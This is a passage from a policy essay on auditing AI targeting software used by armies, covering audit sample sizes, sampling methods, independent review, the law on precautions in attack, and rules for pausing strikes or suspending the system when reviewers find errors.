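The size of an audit depends on how precisely the army wants to know the error rate. If *p* is the error rate and *d* is the margin of error, the number of cases needed for 95 per cent confidence is

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

For an error rate of 10 per cent and a margin of two percentage points, this gives 865 cases. At 50 a day, the army would reach that number on the 18th day. By then the software would have made 18,000 recommendations, including 1,800 false ones, of which reviewers would have looked at about 90. The results would come too late for anyone the army had already attacked by mistake, and would protect others only if somebody acted on them.

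Faster software makes it much more expensive to review every target before an attack, but it doesn't change the cost of an audit, because the formula doesn't depend on how many recommendations the software makes. Vision of Humanity reports a goal of 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. Not all of those would be strikes, but if software recommended targets at that rate around the clock, an audit of 50 reviews a day would still measure its error rate as precisely as before. Reviewing every target before an attack would take 6,000 analysts instead of 250.

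Harder questions need more cases.

| What the army wants to know | Cases | Days at 50 a day |
|---|---:|---:|
| A 10% error rate, to within 2 points | 865 | 18 |
| Whether an update has raised the rate from 10% to 15% | 690 from each version | 14 for each |
| A 10% rate, judged by reviewers who make mistakes | 2,770 | 56 |
| A 10% rate for each of five kinds of target, to within 2 points | 4,325 | 87 |
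| A 1% rate, to within 0.2 points | 9,500 | 190 |

The figure for updates gives the army a four-in-five chance of noticing the change. If engineers update the software every week, reviewers will never see enough cases from one version to compare it with the next. The army could analyse several minor updates together, or ask for fewer of them.

The basic figure of 865 cases assumes that the army learns whether the target in each case it reviews was valid. If it has to estimate the share of valid targets from its reviewers' approval rate, and they approve nine in ten valid targets and two in ten false ones, it will need about three times as many cases.

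An average can also hide a serious fault in one kind of case. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that in early tests Maven's accuracy at identifying tanks was 60 per cent overall but 30 per cent in snow. If suspected command posts make up 5 per cent of recommendations, a random sample of 865 will contain about 43, and the margin of error for that group will be nine percentage points.

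Rare errors are the hardest to measure. If software has an error rate of 1 per cent, reviewers checking 300 cases would find no errors about one time in 20. That result might reassure a commander, but at 1,000 recommendations a day, the software would still recommend about ten false targets.

### Getting by with fewer cases

An army can review fewer cases by dividing recommendations into groups with different error rates and sampling each one separately, which statisticians call stratified sampling. In the invented army, 30 per cent of low-confidence recommendations are false (60 of 200), compared with 5 per cent of the rest (40 of 800). Results vary more in the low-confidence group, so each review there removes more uncertainty. If staff take about a third of the sample from that group, then weight the results to reflect its true share of one fifth, they need 680 cases instead of 865.

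Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in *Science* in 2023, can save more. A cheap program guesses the answer in every case, and people check a random sample to find out how far the guesses are off. For an audit, the program would guess which recommendations are false. The estimated error rate is

$$\hat q=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}f_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j-f_j)$$

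Here *f* is 1 if the program labels a recommendation false and 0 otherwise, and *y* is 1 if the checkers find it false and 0 otherwise. The first term averages the program's labels over all *N* recommendations, and the second corrects that average using the *n* cases that people have checked.

For example, suppose the program calls 720 of 8,000 recommendations false, or 9 per cent. In a random sample of 400 of the 8,000, it also calls 9 per cent false, or 36, but checkers find that 40 are. The program's figure is one percentage point too low, so the corrected estimate is 10 per cent. If the program and the checkers disagree in 16 of the 400 cases, the margin of error is about two points. Without the program's guesses, checkers would need to review 865 cases to get the same precision.

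The program can be biased, because the checked cases correct for that, but its guesses have to be informative. A program that called one recommendation in ten false at random would roughly double the number of checked cases needed, though a later version of the method gives poor guesses less weight. The checkers' answers also have to be right, because no statistical method can correct errors that come from an outdated database.

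### A sample that commanders do not choose

Both methods work only if staff draw the cases at random, with known chances of selection. A commander who picked the cases might send reviewers the strongest folders to get a good score, which would make the software look more accurate than it is. He or she might instead send the most doubtful ones, because those seem the best use of an analyst's time, and the software would then look less accurate than it is.

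If commanders can postpone the audit when staff are busy, they could bias the result even without choosing which cases are audited. In another invented example, a month has 20 quiet days, with 600 recommendations a day and an 8 per cent error rate, and ten busy days, with 1,800 a day and a 14 per cent error rate. The true rate for the month is 11.6 per cent. An audit that stopped on busy days would report 8 per cent, and adding more cases from quiet days would make that estimate more precise without bringing it closer to the true rate.

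An office outside the command should therefore draw the sample, and should keep doing so on the busiest days, even if it can take only a few cases. The commander could still send extra cases for review, as long as staff left them out of the estimate.

That office could sample only recorded recommendations, and the American military says it cannot know whether it used AI in particular strikes. One of these strikes killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, in Iraq in February 2024, and the military later accepted that it had killed him unintentionally. Airwars reports, however, that a senior American official said at the time that the strikes had used AI targeting. Without records of the recommendations, the military cannot estimate the software's error rate in those strikes, however large its reserve. Just Security reports that a bill by Senator Mark Kelly would require the Pentagon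 to keep records of targeting decisions.

### The case for speed

Officers who want faster targeting often argue first that they had information they could not use. Joseph Votel, who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his staff were "leaving a lot of information on the floor" because they had too few analysts. Even a slow and conscientious staff can bomb a warehouse that has become a shelter if nobody reads the report of the change. Software that processes every report could make targeting more accurate as well as faster.

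The saving in staff could be very large. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that with Maven, 20 people in the XVIII Airborne Corps did targeting work in 2022 that had taken 2,000 people during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. The two operations were very different, so the ratio is probably rough. But if it is anywhere near right, the army has enough staff to spare for an audit. Adding 13 reviewers to a team of 20 would be a large increase, but it would use less than 1 per cent of the posts saved. A screening programme could similarly put a little of the reading time that AI saves into blind readings.

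Speed also matters because the enemy is making decisions too. ARI urges safeguards, but its *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) accepts that there is a serious case for military AI. It describes the advantage using the OODA loop, in which each side observes, orients itself, decides and acts, and the faster side can act before the other has adjusted. Admiral Cooper, in a statement that Democracy Now! broadcast, said AI helps American leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react".

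A mobile rocket launcher may stop for 20 minutes, fire and drive away. If staff spend two hours reviewing the target file, its rockets may hit a town or the army's own soldiers before they finish. A check that prevents one mistaken attack can therefore lead to deaths elsewhere, including civilian deaths.

Just Security cites a report that the United States selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, ten times as many as it could have processed before Maven. It also cites a sworn declaration by the Pentagon's chief AI officer, who said that Grok, xAI's chatbot, had contributed to Maven workflows used to strike 2,000 targets within 96 hours. American and Israeli forces together struck 17,000 targets in 40 days, a pace that Airwars called nearly unprecedented in modern conflict. Just Security cautions that nobody can definitively conclude that AI made this pace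 possible, although American commanders say it helps them act faster.

Some officers expect a war between major powers to be faster still. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that David Deptula, a retired general who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, doubts that a targeting system built for fighting insurgents would be useful in a war with China. But he told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the chain of decisions leading to an attack and AI that controls it. An audit would help a commander find out which kind the headquarters has.

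American policy in 2026 strongly favours speed. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that "we absolutely have to stay ahead" and named targeting cycles among the things AI improves (Lee, 2026, *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI*). In June, President Trump directed the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). His memorandum also called for "maintaining rigorous oversight" but did not specify who would provide it or what it would involve (Small Wars Journal, 2026).

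Trump also ordered the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons by early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Rules for autonomous weapons could easily omit software that only recommends targets. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that a House committee wanted to extend the directive to cover target selection and mission planning.

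### The critics in Washington

On 16 September 2026, the US House of Representatives' Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held a hearing on military AI. Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions that AI has shaped (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The witness list in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026) includes specialists from Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, an ethicist, and Steven Feldstein, who has argued that leaders mistake the number of strikes for success.

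Branka Marijan, a researcher at a Canadian think tank, writes in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* that software influences which information commanders see, which options look credible and how long they have to think. If they also feel pressure to strike many targets, their judgment can become a procedure they complete instead of real reflection. Marijan wants operators to have enough time, training and authority to question a recommendation. The campaign group Article 36 goes further and says the pattern so far is a growing volume of attacks "with scant human evaluation".

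Strike totals are weak evidence of how carefully anybody examined each target, since a large staff can examine many at once, though the critics may still be right about the pace. At two hours each, as in the example, blind reviews of the 13,000 targets that American forces reportedly struck in 38 days would have required about 86 analysts a day. The military has more than 100,000 Maven users, but finding 86 qualified analysts whose habits have not been shaped by Maven would be much harder than that number suggests. An audit that compared busy days with quiet ones could provide better evidence. If operators approved 30 per cent of false recommendations on quiet days and 60 per cent on busy days, with equally difficult cases, the critics would have a strong argument that speed was weakening the human check.

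Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) criticises ordinary tests of AI models for revealing little about how people use a system under stress, short of time and within a military hierarchy. An audit of decisions from real operations would avoid part of this problem because the operators would have made them under those conditions. The reviewers can work calmly because their task is to establish what the operators should have seen.

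A review of target identity would not check proportionality, the rule that forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. In *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), the legal scholar Jessica Dorsey fears that software will reduce this judgment to arithmetic. Commanders already use a "non-combatant casualty cutoff value", a preset threshold for expected civilian deaths. If the software predicts four deaths at the warehouse and the cutoff is five, an officer may approve the attack without asking whether destroying a few rockets is worth four lives. Approving attacks this way quickly and on a large scale could harm more civilians.

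Dorsey accepts that such software can also help armies protect civilians. The difficulty for a reserve is that no later discovery can prove a proportionality judgment correct, even if investigators find out exactly who was in the building. An army could still measure the software's influence by showing the predicted number of deaths to a random half of its reviewers and asking the rest to estimate the harm themselves and write down their reasons. If the first group approved many more attacks, seeing the prediction would be changing their judgment, and legal advisers could look at why.

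A bill by Senator Elissa Slotkin, described in Just Security, would let the defence secretary waive a ban on certain autonomous weapons only if their error rate was no higher than a human operator's. To apply that test, the Pentagon would have to measure how often people err on the same task without the machine, and a reserve could supply that figure for targeting software. The Senate's draft defence bill kept the ban but dropped the waiver. Just Security also notes that the Senate proposals do not address the pace and scale of attacks, or settle how much time and independence an operator needs.

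### The duty to do everything feasible

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that they are not attacking civilians or civilian objects. The United States and Israel have not ratified the protocol, but Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, thinks the rule is probably customary law, which binds even states that have not joined the treaty.

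The word "feasible" in Article 57 leaves room for military needs. When Britain ratified the protocol, it said it understood the word to mean "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances, including humanitarian and military ones. So Article 57 doesn't require two hours of blind review before an attack launched while rockets are falling, and its text doesn't prescribe blind review for other attacks either.

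An audit could nevertheless help an army to comply. Wolf argues that verification begins before an operator looks at a recommendation, when lawyers decide which classes of people or objects are lawful targets and staff choose a method for recognising them and the features it will use. Wolf illustrates this with press reports, which Israel disputes, that a system called Lavender gave most residents of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 and proposed everyone above a threshold as a target. According to the reports, operators then checked only that the person was male. Before an army relied on such a threshold, blind reviews of people just above and below it could show how many civilians it wrongly included. If a quarter of a system's recommendations were found to be false but the army changed nothing, it would struggle to argue that it had done everything feasible.

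At a Senate hearing, Senator Mark Kelly said he understood that Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had gone "from ten down to one", and asked Cooper whether he would reinstate people if an error in the targeting process came to light (Office of Senator Mark Kelly, *In SASC Hearing, Kelly Demands Answers on Cuts to Civilian Protection Staff*). A short Royal Australian Air Force briefing on the war also relays experts' warnings that the Pentagon lacks the workforce and test facilities to verify AI systems independently.

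A commander who did not make the staff cuts could fairly argue that verification is feasible only to the extent that the available staff can do it. A poor country doesn't break the law merely because it has fewer drones and analysts than a rich one. But Article 57 would offer very little protection if a government could weaken its duty by dismissing the people who carry it out. The committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing campaign for the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia tribunal called the duty "high but not absolute", and said that a commander must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence. On that view, the duty covers some of the preparation as well as the final check.

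An army usually also chooses how many attacks to make. If it has enough reviewers to verify 200 planned targets a day, it can limit itself to attacking those 200. If it attacks 1,000, it has made proper verification of the other 800 infeasible by deciding not to wait. The argument is weaker when the enemy sets the pace, because an army under bombardment may be unable to postpone its response safely. No court seems to have decided how far a state can rely on a staff shortage it created, so this is an argument about what the rule should mean.

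### Targets that can wait

Armies call an attack deliberate if they plan it well in advance, and time-sensitive if they must act quickly against a target that is dangerous or likely to disappear. A pre-strike review would have very different drawbacks in the two cases.

In an invented example, a machine recommends 100 rocket stores and 100 mobile launchers as targets, and ten recommendations in each group are false. In a two-hour blind review, reviewers would object to eight of the ten false recommendations in each group. If one store in 100 is emptied during those two hours, the army loses about one of its 90 valid targets. If six launchers in ten drive off in that time, it loses 54 of the 90. Reviewing stores before an attack would make sense under almost any plausible figures, but reviewing launchers the same way often would not.

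Reviewing deliberate targets may not delay any flights, because the 36 hours between the closing of the target list and the first flights leave room for a two-hour review and several hours of arbitration. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco see AI as an opportunity to shorten the 72-hour cycle for planning air attacks. Planners who shorten it should decide how much of the time saved to keep for checking, because every review would cause a delay if the cycle lasted only a few hours.

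Many of the targets in the first hours of a war are even older. Analysts had compiled the target lists for Iran over many years, so reviewers could have examined thousands of files before the war began, leaving only a last check for recent changes, such as a new wall or children in a schoolyard. The 1,000 targets of the first day are therefore a poor argument against reviewing fixed buildings.

For time-sensitive targets, a second officer could watch the raw video for two minutes, without the software's label, and say what the vehicle appears to be. This check would be much weaker than a full review, because the officer would have no time to look for other evidence. The army could compensate by auditing a larger share of these attacks afterwards, perhaps one in five instead of one in 20. If soldiers are under fire, the commander may have to skip even the short check, but the case should still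 go into the audit pool.

Commanders would have an incentive to call a target urgent to avoid the review. The strike team in Kabul thought it faced an urgent threat, yet it had eight hours, enough for several blind reviews. The rule could therefore depend on the time available instead of whether the target is called urgent. The system would send each case to a blind reviewer as soon as staff opened a file, and the commander would have to wait for the answer unless waiting posed a specific danger.

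### What should follow a disagreement

A reviewer's objection is of little use if nobody has to respond to it. Some of the American bills partly address this. According to Just Security, a bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would send uncertain or anomalous outputs for further human review, one by Senator Adam Schiff would require operators to be able to switch systems off, and the Senate's defence bill would train people to question and override such systems. These measures would help most when an output looks uncertain or an operator notices something odd. A blind reviewer can also object to a recommendation that looked ordinary to everyone else.

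For a deliberate attack, an objection should automatically pause the attack. An arbitrator would then have a fixed time, perhaps 12 hours, to examine the evidence on each side. Since tiebreakers often side with a machine that is wrong, the attack should go ahead only if somebody has answered the specific objection. If the reviewer says that the building has been a clinic since March, for example, replying that the software is usually reliable would not be enough.

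If the doubt remains when the time runs out, the army should drop the attack or collect more intelligence. Additional Protocol I similarly requires attackers to treat places such as schools and homes as civilian when their use is in doubt. A commander could overrule a pause to prevent an imminent attack, but would have to record the reason and send the case to reviewers afterwards.

When the arbitrator confirms a serious error, staff should look for others with the same cause without waiting for more statistics. A reviewer who had found in time that the record on the school at Minab was out of date might have saved it, but the army would also have needed to pause every other attack that relied on equally old entries in the same database.

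Suspending the whole system needs a higher threshold, because even good software will sometimes make many errors in a day by chance. If the army accepts an error rate of 10 per cent and reviews 50 cases a day, it should expect about five errors a day, but ten or more would occur by chance about once every 41 days. A more reliable rule would be to suspend the system if a week's 350 cases contained 50 or more errors. At the accepted rate, that would happen by chance only about once in three years. If the true rate doubled to 20 per cent, the rule would almost certainly detect it within the week. It would detect a rise to 15 per cent in that time only about two times in three, so staff would also need to watch the trend over several weeks.

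The army should choose the threshold before it sees the results, and an officer who isn't responsible for the number of strikes should have the power to suspend the system. A commander is more likely to accept this if a suspension doesn't stop all operations. If the errors involve suspected command posts, for example, engineers could switch off only those recommendations. They could also restore an earlier version of the software, or analysts could take over the affected category if they have practised working without the system.

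Staff should record both the benefits and the drawbacks of the pauses. After three months, the commander of a hypothetical army might learn that 200 pauses had stopped 40 attacks on harmless buildings and let 12 valid targets escape. If ten of the 12 were vehicles, the army could shorten the pause for vehicles and leave it unchanged for buildings.
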